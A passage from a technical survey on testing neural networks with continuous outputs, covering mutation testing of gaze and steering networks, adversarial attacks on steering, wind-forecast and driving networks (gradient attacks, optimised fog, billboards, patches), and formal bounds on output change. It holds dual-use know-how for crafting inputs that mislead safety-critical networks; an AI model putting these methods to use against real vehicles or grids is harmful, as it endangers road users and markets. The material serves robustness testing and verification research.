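*DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) uses DeepCrime's undetected mutants as targets for generating new tests. Its experiments cover a digit classifier and a gaze network, but no steering network. The gaze network takes an image of an eye and the angle of the head, and returns two angles for the direction of gaze. An error of 5 degrees or less counts as acceptable.

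The eye images come from UnityEyes, a program that renders an eye from settings such as its direction, skin texture and lighting. DeepMetis changes these settings step by step and prefers images with a low value of

f(x) = Σ (5° − error of mutant copy i on x)

summed over several copies of the mutant. If five copies have errors of 3, 4, 6, 4 and 5.5 degrees, f is 2.5. Larger errors lower it further. The search also rewards images that differ from those already found. It keeps an image only if at least one copy of the original stays within the tolerance and at least one copy of the mutant does not.

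The full gaze test set of 25,857 images already had a mutation score of 92.5%, so Riccio and colleagues reduced it to a weak set of 4,000. This set missed 38 mutants. They discarded 28 as probably equivalent and ran the search on the other ten:

| Fault in the gaze network | Weak test set | After search with one mutant copy | After search with five mutant copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong training labels | 86% | 86% | 88% |
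| Missing training data | 67% | 79% | 87% |
| Unbalanced training data | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy training data | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| Lower learning rate | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| Fewer training rounds | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Added activation function | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Added regularisation, first case | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Added regularisation, second case | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Different initial weights | 0% | 0% | 40% |
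| Average | 29% | 40% | 68% |

The figures are mutation scores for faults with an adjustable strength, and for other faults they are the share of ten searches that led to detection. The averages cover only faults that the weak set had missed at some strength, so they cannot be compared with the 92.5% for the full test set.

Using five copies works much better than using one, probably because a search against a single copy can fit that copy's random peculiarities. The improvement required 517 new images on average. Riccio and colleagues give this as 0.005% of the training data, but 517 out of 103,428 is 0.5%. The images need no manual labelling, since UnityEyes records the direction of gaze in each one.

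They also compared DeepMetis with DeepJanus, another test generator, which averaged only 33%. But DeepJanus added just 76 images, so some of DeepMetis's advantage may come from its larger number of tests.

To imitate an unknown fault, Riccio and colleagues left out one mutant, generated images for the others, and checked whether the enlarged test set detected the missing one. It did so in 82% of runs. For the gaze network alone, the rate calculated from the counts is 71%, with only one success in ten for missing training data and three in ten for fewer training rounds. The enlarged sets contained between 4,197 and 4,779 new images in addition to the original 4,000. Without a comparison against the same number of random eye images, it is unclear how much of the success comes from the search.

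### Which images reveal the fault?

In the row for noisy training data, the score fell from 25% to 15% after the search with one mutant copy, although the test set had only gained images. Unlike coverage, this score can fall when images are added, because the statistical rule uses an average over the whole set. The new images can hide a difference that was previously large enough to detect.

The same effect can hide a dangerous steering fault. Suppose a mutant fails in sharp bends, which make up 1% of the test images, and the failure adds 0.09 to the squared error of each. If the original was accurate there, the mutant's error is 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. With the steering ratio and wheelbase used earlier, a constant error of that size puts the car 2.4 metres off its path after 30 metres. But the MSE over the whole set rises by only 0.0009. With the standard deviation from the earlier example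 and 20 copies, d is 0.57 and p is about 0.08, so the rule does not detect the mutant.

The average also does not identify the images that revealed a mutant. DeepCrime therefore has a second definition, which applies to individual images. An image x with label y contributes to detection for copy i if

|Nᵢ(x) − y| < δ and |Mᵢ(x) − y| ≥ δ

where Nᵢ is a copy of the original, Mᵢ a copy of the mutant, and δ the tolerance. If this holds for 12 of 20 pairs, the image has a detection probability of 0.6.

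*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) uses both definitions. The tool groups similar images into clusters without using the network under test. To evaluate the clusters, De Vita and colleagues took mutants from DeepCrime, computed the MSE of 20 copies for the continuous-output networks, and applied the statistical rule. They then identified the contributing images, which they define as those the mutant's copies get wrong more often than the original's. Two of their six datasets have continuous outputs, one for steering and one for gaze.

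For steering, between one and five clusters were enough to detect each mutant. Across all experiments, the selected clusters contained 9% of the images and detected every mutant, while a random selection of the same size had a 65% chance of doing so. The selected clusters detect every mutant by construction, because De Vita and colleagues add clusters until the rule detects the mutant. They also start with the clusters with the highest share of contributing images, which requires knowing the mutant's errors. The comparison shows that images that reveal a mutant tend to resemble each other, but a tester facing an unknown fault could not rank the clusters in this way.

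The steering results also depend on a generous tolerance of 0.3 radians (17 degrees), as in the example above. If a mutant steers 10 degrees too far on an image, that image does not count as contributing, even if the original network was exactly right.

### Fewer mutants, and whether they resemble real faults

Training so many networks takes a long time. DeepCrime tests about six versions to find, to within 5 percentage points, the smallest deletion of training data that can be detected. It trains 20 copies of each version, so a single type of mutation requires about 120 training runs. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite a case in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier.

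Altering trained networks avoids the need to train new ones, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) warn in *MuFF* that existing methods of this kind often produce unstable mutants, meaning that the same alteration can have different effects on different copies of a network.

Ahmed and Makedonski instead reduce the number of mutants. They train five copies of each network and use detection probabilities for individual inputs in place of a verdict on the whole test set. They then keep the types and strengths of mutation that most often produce mutants that are both hard to detect and similar to real faults. They measure similarity as

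realism = Σ min(pₘ(x), p_f(x)) / Σ max(pₘ(x), p_f(x))

where pₘ(x) and p_f(x) are the probabilities that input x detects the mutant and the real fault. Suppose three inputs detect the real fault with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the mutant with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The realism is 0.6 / 1.6, or about 0.38. A value of 1 would mean that the same inputs reveal both equally often.

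The method reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, on faults that were not used in the selection. Typical difficulty and realism hardly changed. Training five copies of each remaining mutant still takes 10,970 runs.

Realism was low, with a median between about 0.15 and 0.30 for most types of mutation, so the inputs that revealed a mutant often differed from those that revealed the real fault. Some mutants came close to 1, but no type of mutation did so consistently. DeepCrime's mutations imitate the causes of real faults, but they do not necessarily produce similar errors. Ahmed (2025) notes that real faults are difficult to collect in large numbers, which limits how thoroughly anyone can check whether mutants resemble them.

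All of these results come from classifiers, and Ahmed and Makedonski leave continuous outputs to future work. A tester could adapt their method by replacing "correctly classified" with "within the tolerance", as DeepCrime does. How realistic a steering mutant appears would then depend on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 17 degrees, a mutant and a real fault could appear similar because both fail in the same few sharp bends, even if they behave differently on the rest of the road.

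## Searching for inputs that push the output far from its correct value

Mutation testing alters the network to judge the tests, whereas an attack searches for an input on which the unchanged network performs badly. The search produces an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input calculated for that particular network. DeepTest and DeepRoad add weather to the input and observe the output, but an attack looks for the worst change that the tester allows. An attack is therefore useful even to testers who are not worried about hackers.

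Most attacks need access to the network's weights (a "white-box" setting) to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each input value.

### What replaces the decision boundary

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) explains that attacks on classifiers aim to cross a decision boundary. A network that outputs a steering angle has no such boundary. Almost any change to an image alters the angle a little, so an attack that only had to change the output would nearly always succeed. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe this as the absence of "natural margins".

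Researchers use two goals instead. One is the largest output change within a fixed input budget ε, as in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018):

maximise |N(x + δ) − N(x)| subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here N is the network, x the input, δ the perturbation and ‖δ‖ its size. The other goal is the smallest input change that moves the output by a set tolerance t. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which deals with networks that interpret electrical recordings of the brain, measures the movement from the label y:

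minimise ‖δ‖ subject to N(x + δ) − y ≥ t

To push the output down instead, the condition becomes N(x + δ) ≤ y − t.

The first goal gives a result in degrees, which the tester can compare with a requirement for the steering. The second gives the size of the input change, which shows how easily something could cause the error. If the network is already off by t in the chosen direction on an image, the second goal requires no change, so the tester should leave that image out.

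### A network with three inputs

Consider a network that only multiplies and adds:

N(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃

Suppose each input may change by at most 0.1. To raise the output as much as possible, an attacker raises x₁ and x₃ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ by 0.1. The output rises by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. Reversing all three changes lowers it by 0.6. In general, the largest change in the output is the limit on each input's change times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2). The same formula works for the second goal, and shows that moving the output by 0.3 takes a change of 0.05 in each input.

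The result depends on how the tester measures the size of the perturbation. If the sizes of the changes to all inputs can add up to at most 0.3, the attacker does best by changing only x₁, by the full 0.3, which moves the output by 0.9. On images, a limit of this kind leads to perturbations that alter only a few pixels.

An image has far more than three inputs. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 values. Suppose that each value has a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and may change by one brightness level, which is 1/255. The output can then change by at most 49,152 × 0.001 / 255, or 0.19. If the output is a steering-wheel angle in radians, that is 11 degrees. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out and the output typically moves by only 0.05 degrees, so random noise is a poor substitute for an attack.

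Real networks are not linear, but for small changes the gradient plays the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

where ∇J is the gradient of J, the quantity that the attacker wants to increase. Projected gradient descent (PGD), also used in the coverage experiments, takes several smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget.

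With two outputs, as in TaxiNet, the worst perturbation for one may have little effect on the other. Suppose the distance output has weights (3, −1, 2), the angle output has weights (1, 2, 0), and each input can change by at most 0.1. The perturbation that raises the distance most, by 0.6, lowers the angle by only 0.1, while a different perturbation could raise the angle by 0.3. The tester therefore has to attack each output separately or decide how much each should count in a combined attack.

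### Two traps in the squared error

Attack programs often set J to the squared error because training minimises that error. This causes a different problem for each choice of reference.

If the reference is the network's own output on the unaltered input, then

J = (N(x + δ) − N(x))²

and its gradient is

2 × (N(x + δ) − N(x)) × ∇N(x + δ)

At the start δ is 0, so the bracket is 0 and so is the whole gradient. FGSM then returns the original input. In the example with three inputs, it would find a change of 0 instead of 0.6, and a tester could conclude that the network is robust when the attack had failed. PGD fails in the same way unless it starts from a random point near the input.

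If the reference is the label, the gradient at the start is

2 × (N(x) − y) × ∇N(x)

The gradient is zero only if the output is exactly right, but its direction depends on whether the output is already too high or too low. Suppose the output is 2 and the label is 1.9. The first step raises the output to 2.6, an error of 0.7. Lowering it to 1.4 would have given an error of 0.5, so the attack has found the larger error, but not necessarily the more harmful one. If a forecast of electricity demand is slightly too high, the attack pushes it higher and never tests whether a perturbation could make it too low, which may be the more serious error. Further steps rarely correct this, because the gradient keeps pointing the same way as the error grows.

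A tester can avoid both problems by attacking the output directly, once with J = N(x + δ) and once with J = −N(x + δ). This takes twice as long, but it shows how far the output can move in each direction.

### An early attack on steering angles

Chernikova and colleagues adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack, originally designed for classifiers, to their Epoch network. Their attack minimises

‖σ‖₂ − c × (F(x + σ) − y)²

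where σ is the perturbation, ‖σ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of its squared values, F is the network and c is a constant. A larger c favours a larger error over a smaller perturbation. They tried several values and settled on 100. Since the label is the reference, the search begins by enlarging whatever error is already there.

They attacked 100 images and compared each image's squared error with and without the attack. The third column below is the square root of the second, so it shows the factor by which the error itself grew.

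| Percentile of images | Squared error, attacked / original | Error, attacked / original | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.19 | 1.1 | 0.007 |
| 25th | 1.38 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 50th | 2.43 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 75th | 6.31 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 90th | 20.88 | 4.6 | 0.57 |
| Maximum | 69 | 8.3 | Not given |

The abstract highlights a 69-fold increase in squared error, but a ratio can be large simply because the original error was tiny. If errors are measured in radians at the steering wheel, an attack that raises the error from 0.001 to 0.0083 multiplies the squared error by 69, yet the new error is less than half a degree. Raising the error from 0.1 to 0.156 multiplies the squared error by only 2.43, the median ratio, but adds more than 3 degrees of error.

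The 100 images also seem to have been unusually easy. The network's mean squared error is 0.03, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.17. On the attacked images, the largest squared error was only 0.002 before the attack (an error of 0.045) and 0.014 after it (an error of 0.12, or 6.8 degrees if the labels are in radians). The same increase of about 0.07, added to a typical error of 0.17, would only have doubled the squared error.

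In the image that Chernikova and colleagues show, the predicted angle moves from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The caption gives a squared error of 0.0016 before the attack and 0.05 after it. The caption is probably wrong, because 0.05 conflicts with both the maximum of 0.014 in the text and the angles. The paper divides angles by 25, which gives outputs of −0.17 and −0.09. The original error is the square root of 0.0016, or 0.04, so the label is either −0.21 or −0.13. The attacked output is at most 0.12 from either label, so its squared error is at most 0.0144.

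The effect still matters. If the label is −0.21 radians, the driver turned the wheel 12 degrees to the left, and the attack reduced the network's output from 9.7 to 5.2 degrees.

Spread evenly over the image, the median perturbation would change each value by only about 0.06 of a brightness level. In Chernikova and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has taken over a computer inside the car and alters the camera's messages. If those messages carry whole brightness levels, rounding would erase an evenly spread change of this size. The attack shows a weakness in the network, but an attacker might need a larger perturbation to exploit it.

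### Attacks as numerical instability

Engineers call a calculation numerically unstable if a slight change in its input can greatly change the result. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, suggest that adversarial perturbations are a symptom of such instability in the function the network has learned.

Penalising a network during training whenever a small input change alters its output is a reasonable remedy for a classifier, because the predicted class should stay the same. But a continuous output often has to change, since a slightly sharper bend needs a slightly larger steering angle. Penalising every change would push the network towards returning the same number for every input.

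Nguyen and Raff therefore use the training data to estimate how much change is normal. For each training input xᵢ, the method works as follows:

1. Find the nearest other training input and call it xⱼ.
2. Draw random points around xᵢ, within a radius proportional to the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ.
3. Measure how far the network's output at each point differs from its output at xᵢ.
4. Ignore the difference if it is no larger than |yᵢ − yⱼ|, the difference between the two labels. Otherwise, add its square to the penalty.

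If the two labels differ by 3 degrees, a 2-degree change in the output adds no penalty, while a 4-degree change adds a penalty of 16. Training minimises the usual squared error plus a multiple of the average penalty. On driving video, the nearest input would usually be a neighbouring frame with almost the same label, so both the radius and the permitted change would be very small. The method might then protect only against tiny perturbations.

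Nguyen and Raff tested the defence on small networks with one hidden layer, which predict six quantities from tables of figures. Their attacks use the label as the reference and may change each input by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows the mean squared error on the test data, averaged over six training runs:

| Predicted quantity | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, PGD | Defence, no attack | Defence, PGD |
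|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders in a community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94.1 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

Under attack, the defence did better than both tested alternatives on every quantity except malware risk, where a penalty on the gradient reduced the error to 0.157.

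The defence's five wins out of six are not equally convincing. For house prices, the defence clearly helps. It cuts the typical error under attack from about $7,000 to $5,000 without reducing accuracy when there is no attack. For murders, the defence makes the error seven times smaller both with and without an attack. The attack still raises the error by 14% with the defence, compared with 9% without it, so the penalty improved the training, not the resistance to attack. For turbine decay, the difference between 0.0132 and 0.0127 is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

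Nguyen and Raff also looked for other reasons why some inputs are easier to attack, such as a large label or a lack of similar training data, and found no consistent pattern. Instability therefore remains a plausible but unproven cause. They acknowledge that changing the input may slightly change the correct answer. For example, a house with slightly more rooms is worth more, so part of the "error" an attack causes may be a correct response.

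Networks that take images can be sensitive to much smaller changes. Yu and colleagues tested six networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Their typical error was about 9 years, but it rose to between 10.8 and 12.2 years when FGSM changed each pixel value by one brightness level out of 255.

### Fog designed to cause errors

A perturbation does not have to be invisible. Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained a generator to add fog that looks natural but changes the steering angle as much as possible. They started from CycleGAN, an image-translation method with two generators, one that adds fog and one that removes it. Training requires the foggy images to resemble real fog, and the round trip to restore the original scene. To this they added a term for the steering angle, so that the generator minimises

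(1 − α) × L + α × (θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|)

where L is CycleGAN's own loss, φ(x) is the foggy image and θ is the smallest deviation they wanted. They chose α = 0.2 and θ = 0.5 radians.

θ has no effect in the formula as printed, because it is a constant that adds the same amount to the loss for every image and drops out of the gradient. The generator is still rewarded for larger deviations after reaching 0.5 radians, which makes the images worse. Replacing the bracket with 0 once the deviation exceeds θ would make θ a true target. However, Machiraju and Balasubramanian report worse images with θ = 0 than with θ = 0.5, which the printed formula cannot explain. Either their program differs from the formula, or the difference in image quality arose by chance.

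The experiments used a public set of driving recordings, real foggy images from around Zurich, and two steering networks, AutoPilot and Comma AI. The steering angles for the optimised fog differed from those for CycleGAN's ordinary fog by an average of 1.09 radians (62 degrees) for AutoPilot and 0.76 radians (44 degrees) for Comma AI. Fog that looks broadly similar can therefore have a very different effect on steering, so a test with one kind of fog is a poor guide to how a network will behave in the worst kind.

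It is less certain whether such fog could occur. Ten people judged the images, and on average 48% found the optimised fog realistic enough compared with real fog. With α = 0.5, the image quality collapsed. A generator rewarded for large deviations may also learn to hide or distort the road, making the correct angle unclear.

Retraining on the foggy images reduced the average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for Comma AI. The test apparently used fog from the same generator, which had learned to cause errors in the original networks. A fairer test would train a new generator against the retrained networks, because they may have learned to handle only the first generator's style of fog.

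### Forecasts that follow an attacker's plan

For some networks, the largest possible error is not what an attacker wants. A forecast of wind power that suddenly triples would arouse suspicion, while a plausible but wrong forecast could move electricity prices unnoticed. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, distinguish three goals:

| Attack | Goal |
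|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the forecast as wrong as possible |
| Semi-targeted | Make it as wrong as possible while keeping it within chosen limits |
| Targeted | Bring it as close as possible to a chosen pattern, such as steadily rising power |

A targeted attack can fail to reach its pattern and still ruin the forecast, so Heinrich and colleagues calculate two scores. Write ŷ for the original forecast, ŷ′ for the attacked one, y for the true values and z for the attacker's pattern:

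performance score = exp(1 − RMSE(ŷ′, y) / RMSE(ŷ, y))

deformation score = exp(1 − RMSE(ŷ, z) / RMSE(ŷ′, z))

Both scores reach their maximum of 1 when the attack achieves nothing. Suppose the attack doubles the forecast's error from 5% to 10% of the installed capacity and reduces the forecast's distance from the attacker's pattern from 40% to 10%. The performance score is exp(1 − 2) = 0.37 and the deformation score is exp(1 − 4) = 0.05. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.37 × 0.05 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.09. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low, so a network has to resist both kinds of damage to score well.

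The performance score has the same weakness as the ratios in the steering attack. An error that grows from 0.5% to 2.5% of capacity scores 0.02, which is worse than the 0.37 for an error that grows from 20% to 40%, although the second is far more serious. The deformation score can also mislead. Its version for semi-targeted attacks is 1 whenever the original forecast already lies within the attacker's limits, even though the attacker has what they wanted.

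Heinrich and colleagues attacked two kinds of network. One forecasts the output of a single wind farm from a short series of wind speeds. The other forecasts the output of all Germany from weather maps of 100 by 85 cells. The attacks could change each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. "Adversarial training" in the table means training on attacked inputs, which the program recalculates as the network changes. The figures are RMSE in percent of installed capacity:

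| Network | Training | No attack | Random noise | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wind farm | Ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| Single wind farm | Adversarial | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| Germany | Ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Germany | Adversarial | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

The network for Germany was more accurate than the wind-farm network without an attack but performed far worse under attack. Targeted attacks could push its forecasts close to all four target patterns, including an unrealistic zigzag, and its average overall score was 0.00 or 0.01 for each pattern. The wind-farm network scored at least 0.86. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference. The Germany network's five weather maps contain 42,500 wind speeds, and many tiny changes add up, as in the linear example. Random noise had almost no effect on either network,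 even though the program tried 100 versions and kept the most damaging one.

This experiment also limits how far the correct answer can move, which most attacks on continuous outputs do not. Heinrich and colleagues calculated from the power curve of a common turbine that changing the wind speed by 0.5 metres per second should never change the power by more than 10% of the turbine's capacity. The error for Germany rose by 41 percentage points, so most of that increase must be a fault in the network. The wind-farm network's error rose by only 2.4 points, which could be a reasonable response to the changed wind.

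Adversarial training raised the overall scores for targeted attacks on Germany to between 0.69 and 0.79. It also raised the ordinary error from 5.24% to 6.22%, and the operator would have this higher error every day, even if no one attacked.

### One goal for each facial key-point

A search can also explore inputs that differ greatly from each other if something supplies the correct output for each. *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) does this for a network that locates 27 points on a driver's face, such as the corners of the eyes. IEE, a car-industry supplier, uses such networks to detect whether the driver is watching the road. A simulator renders each face and records the true position of each point, so the search doesn't need to keep the changes small.

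The error for one point is its distance from the correct position, divided by the height or width of the face, whichever is larger. IEE treats errors above 0.05 as critical, which is 1 centimetre on a face 20 centimetres tall.

Because an average over all the points could hide one that is badly wrong, Ul Haq and colleagues give each point its own goal: find at least one image on which its error is 0.05 or more. Running 27 separate searches would waste time on points that the network never gets badly wrong. They use many-objective algorithms instead, which pursue all the goals together. One of these, MOSA, works roughly like this:

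1. Generate faces with different settings, such as head posture and skin colour, and run the network on them.
2. For each point, store the image with the largest error so far.
3. Select the images that come closest to an unmet goal, then combine and alter their settings to make new faces.
4. Repeat, concentrating on the goals that remain, until the time runs out.

The search doesn't use the network's internals, so it suits companies that buy their networks from a supplier. On average, it produced critical errors for more than 93% of the points, or about 25 of the 27, while random search did so for 41%, or about 11.

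However, Ul Haq and colleagues stress that many of these errors were unavoidable. A shadow may hide a point so completely that no network could locate it from the image. The 93% therefore measures how well the search works rather than how bad the network is. Ul Haq and colleagues also derived rules that link critical errors to conditions such as head posture. Engineers can use these rules to decide which images to add to the training data, or which points the gaze detector should not rely on.

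### Billboards, patches and newer driving networks

An attacker outside the car cannot alter every pixel but may be able to change one object completely. In the example with three inputs, an attacker who controls only x₂, the input with the smallest weight, can still move the output by 1 by changing x₂ by 1. DeepBillboard and PhysGAN apply this idea to roadside billboards, computing a picture that misleads a steering network in many consecutive images as the car drives past. DeepManeuver does the same in a simulator.

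Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, compare DeepManeuver with their own method, a digital attack that covers the whole image. UniAda calculates a single faint perturbation for an entire video and targets steering and acceleration together. The attacker chooses the direction, for example a larger steering angle, which avoids the second trap described above. The program also adjusts the weights of the two outputs as it runs so that neither dominates. The table shows the average change in steering angle, in degrees, for three driving networks on 14 videos of urban driving. The DeepManeuver figures are derived from the differences that the paper reports.

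| Network | DeepManeuver | UniAda |
|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 22.6 | 29.2 |
| CILR | 17.0 | 25.6 |
| MotionTransformer | 0.6 | 3.5 |

The choice of network matters much more than the choice of attack. Zhang, Keung and colleagues also report that UniAda changed the steering by more than 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. The 3.5-degree threshold is barely below MotionTransformer's average change, so the 96.3% figure probably does not apply to that network. The average changes in speed ranged from 11 to 22 km/h.

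A large change in a network's output may not change how the car steers. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested printed-style patches in the CARLA simulator against driving systems that combine a network with hand-written rules. On a straight road, the patches made the network aim to the left, but the system sent no command to steer left. For two of the systems, NEAT and TCP, the researchers then bypassed the network and set the aim to a constant left turn. The car still stayed in its lane because GPS-based rules corrected the steering. Testing only the network would have exaggerated the danger of these patches, although a system without such rules would lack this protection. *AD²* (2026) accordingly judges attacks by traffic infractions, whereas two of the earlier studies it lists used the deviation in steering angle.

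A planner that picks the highest-scoring trajectory from a fixed list has a decision boundary, like a classifier, so an attacker only has to make a dangerous trajectory score highest. In *Off the Rails* (2026), barely visible perturbations made the planner DiffusionDrive switch from a safe path to a fast one that didn't account for the car ahead. If the two best trajectories have nearly equal scores, a very small change in the scores can produce a very large change in the path. The tester therefore needs to know how close the scores are and how far apart the trajectories lie.

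## Proving bounds on how far the output can move

An attack shows only that an output can move at least a certain distance. If one attack shifts a steering angle by 3 degrees, a better one might shift it by 10, and a failed attack doesn't prove that large shifts are impossible. Formal verification instead calculates a certified bound, an upper limit on how far any permitted input can move the output.

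*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) states the usual guarantee for a network that locates the centre of a path in an image. With τ as the tolerance, it reads:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ τ

This must hold for every image x′ within distance ε of the original image x, including images nobody has run the network on. The tester still has to choose τ, for example from the width of the lane.

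For a classifier, a proof only has to show that the highest score stays the highest. A continuous output nearly always moves a little, so the proof has to show how far it can move. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids having to prove such a bound by dividing TaxiNet's outputs into classes. One class covers all distances from −1.6 to 1.6 metres, so the output could still move by up to 3.2 metres even if a proof showed that the class stays the same.

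### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest way to calculate a bound is interval propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Most of the networks in this section use ReLUs, neurons that output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of their inputs. Here is a network with two of them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

N(x) = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0.5, and each may change by 0.1. The calculation has three steps:

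1. The inputs lie in the ranges 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.4 to 0.6.
2. The smallest and largest possible sums put h₁ between 1.3 and 1.7, and h₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. The output is smallest when h₁ is 1.3 and h₂ is 0.7, and largest when h₁ is 1.7 and h₂ is 0.3. It therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.4.

This interval is valid but twice as wide as necessary. While both ReLUs are active, the output equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The interval is too wide because the calculation combined h₁ = 1.7 with h₂ = 0.3, which can't occur together, since h₁ = 1.7 requires x₁ = 1.1 and h₂ = 0.3 requires x₁ = 0.9.

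Depth makes this worse, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and again combines values that cannot occur together. With two more hidden layers that compute the same sum and difference, interval propagation gives an output between 0.4 and 3.6, which is now four times as wide as the true range of 1.6 to 2.4.

CROWN, a widely used method, passes formulas from layer to layer instead of ranges. In the example, it keeps h₁ as x₁ + x₂ and h₂ as x₁ − x₂, so the x₁ terms cancel and the bound is exact. It loses precision when a ReLU might be on or off. If the ReLU's input z can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, CROWN replaces the ReLU curve with straight lines above and below it. The upper line is (z + 1) / 2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

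Splitting the input range also tightens the bound. If the tester splits the range of x₁ in the first example in half and runs interval propagation on each half, the output range is 0.7 to 1.3 for both. This bound is a quarter narrower but takes twice as much computation.

### Lipschitz bounds and exact verification

A Lipschitz bound summarises the network's sensitivity in one number L:

|N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

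A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two values, so multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer gives a valid L. In the two-neuron network, each layer can at most double a difference, so L is 4, and changing each input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.4. This bound matches the interval result and is again twice the true movement. An L calculated this way holds around every image, but *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) notes that Lipschitz methods typically need the network's weights and scale poorly to deep networks.

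Exact verification removes the looseness by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases for each uncertain ReLU. Within one combination of cases, the network only multiplies and adds, so a standard solver can find its largest output. But 128 uncertain ReLUs have up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly for every network.

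### Proofs for TaxiNet

In *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) applied exact verification to two small versions of TaxiNet. One has 2,048 input pixels and 128 ReLUs, the other 128 pixels and 176 ReLUs. For 100 images per network, they checked whether changing every pixel by about one, two or four brightness levels out of 255 could move the distance output more than 3 or 9 metres from its expected value.

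Their most successful configuration settled 184 of the 200 questions within an hour each, using eight processor cores. It proved that the output stayed within the limit in 149 cases, taking about two and a half minutes on average, and found a counterexample in 35, taking about half a minute. The other 16 remained undecided.

These proofs do little to show that taxiing is safe. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line. A network whose distance estimate may be off by almost 3 metres could easily break that requirement, and 9 metres is six times the allowed distance. Wu and colleagues chose the limits to get a mixture of provable and unprovable cases for testing their solver. Their printed formula also covers only outputs that are too high, so a full guarantee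 would need a second proof for outputs that are too low.

Changing each pixel independently mostly produces images that no camera would record. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) instead uses a generator network that produces runway images from the aircraft's position and heading. The verification program divides the possible values into cells and calculates the smallest and largest steering command for each cell. The study uses these ranges to prove that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a small heading error stays on it. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

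*SAVER* (2024) replaces proof with sampling. It adds random noise to TaxiNet's images while a simulated aircraft starts 5 metres off the centre line and taxis for 100 metres. The samples indicated that the aircraft had less than a 90% chance of ending within 1 metre of the line. This result has a statistical confidence level and applies only to that kind of noise, whereas a proof covers every input in a set, however unlikely.

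### Proofs for steering networks

Full-size steering networks are much larger. *PRIMA* (2021) reports bounds for NVIDIA's DAVE design with 107,032 neurons, trained on Udacity images and on attacked versions of them. The method analyzes small groups of neurons together, which excludes some impossible combinations like the one in the two-neuron example. It is approximate, so it may fail to prove a limit that holds.

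On the unaltered images, the network's steering angles had a mean absolute error of 7.37 degrees. If every pixel value may change by up to one brightness level, PRIMA takes 130 seconds per image to prove that this error stays below 10.17 degrees. GPUPoly proves a bound of 10.35 degrees in 1.55 seconds per image. If pixel values may change by up to two levels, the proven range of steering angles is on average 16.5 degrees wide with PRIMA and 19.6 with GPUPoly. PRIMA's extra precision therefore matters little for the smallest changes and more for larger ones.

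These are probably degrees at the steering wheel, given the likely unit of the Udacity labels. Most of the proven error of 10.17 degrees is inaccuracy the network would have without the perturbation.

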